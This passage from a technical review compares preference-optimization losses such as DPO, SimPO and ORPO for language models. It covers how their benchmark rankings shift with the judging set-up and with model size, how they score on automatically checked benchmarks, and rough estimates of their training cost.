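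A different judging set-up can also change the results for the same models. *LSC-DPO* (2026), a paper on controlling DPO's learning signal, re-evaluates models that Meng and colleagues released, all trained from the Llama-3-8B base model, and reports results for two Arena-Hard set-ups.

| Loss after SFT | First set-up | Second set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive preference optimization | 22.4% | 7.4% |
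| SimPO | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| IPO | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| ORPO | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| KTO | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 7.7% | 0.5% |

DPO and SimPO swap ranks between the two columns, though their intervals in the second overlap. Most scores in that set-up are below 3%, so it can hardly separate the losses. Contrastive preference optimization ranks first in both columns, even though it has a likelihood term. Wu and colleagues observed that models trained with it write answers about 50% longer than the others do, and that Arena-Hard doesn't penalise length.

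Benchmarks with automatic checks don't rely on a judge, but they often show smaller differences between methods. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify, Yang and colleagues report strict accuracies of 32.4% for the starting model, 33.8% for SimPO, 34.0% for DPO and 35.1% for CPO. Training that improves chat performance can also make a model worse at other tasks. Meng and colleagues found that training on general chat data with DPO, IPO or SimPO reduced accuracy on GSM8K.

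*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares losses at several model sizes and finds that their ranking reverses between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion, SFT scored 18.4%, DPO 14.4% and SimPO 6.9%, below the untrained model's score. At 7 billion, SimPO led with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%, and SFT came last with 76.4%.

The 7B models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, but LoRA made little difference at 3B, so the paper attributes the reversal to model size. But a jump of almost 70 points between 3 and 7 billion parameters seems too large for size alone. The two base models may also differ in their training or in how reliably they produce answers in the expected format.

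The largest models in these experiments have 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the results don't show how the losses would rank at that larger scale. Nearly all the experiments also use a fixed set of responses. If the model generates new responses during training, the pairs change as the model does, and a loss that does well on fixed data may lose its advantage. Gorbatovski and colleagues explicitly limit their bias argument to fixed data.

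### Training cost

None of these comparisons measures memory or speed separately for each loss, but a rough estimate is possible. An 8-billion-parameter reference model at 16-bit precision takes about 16 GB of memory. Running it on both responses increases the computation per training step by about a third, assuming a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass.

Precomputing the reference gaps avoids keeping the reference model in memory during training. The same gaps can be reused for every run in a search over settings, since they don't depend on β or the learning rate. The reference model then takes little compute compared with tuning. Each of Gorbatovski and colleagues' configurations took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, or one to two GPU-days, and all their experiments together used about 651 GPU-days. A loss that needs a wider search can easily use more compute than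 one with a reference model. Sun found that several DPO variants were often more sensitive to their settings than SimPO and didn't consistently beat it.

ORPO's one-stage training also saves less than it might seem, because a separate SFT stage can need little data. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned 8B models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat before preference training. With 10%, about 20,800 conversations, every loss reached at least 95% of its full-data score. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did best, so the ORPO penalty seems to depend more on a good SFT model than DPO does.
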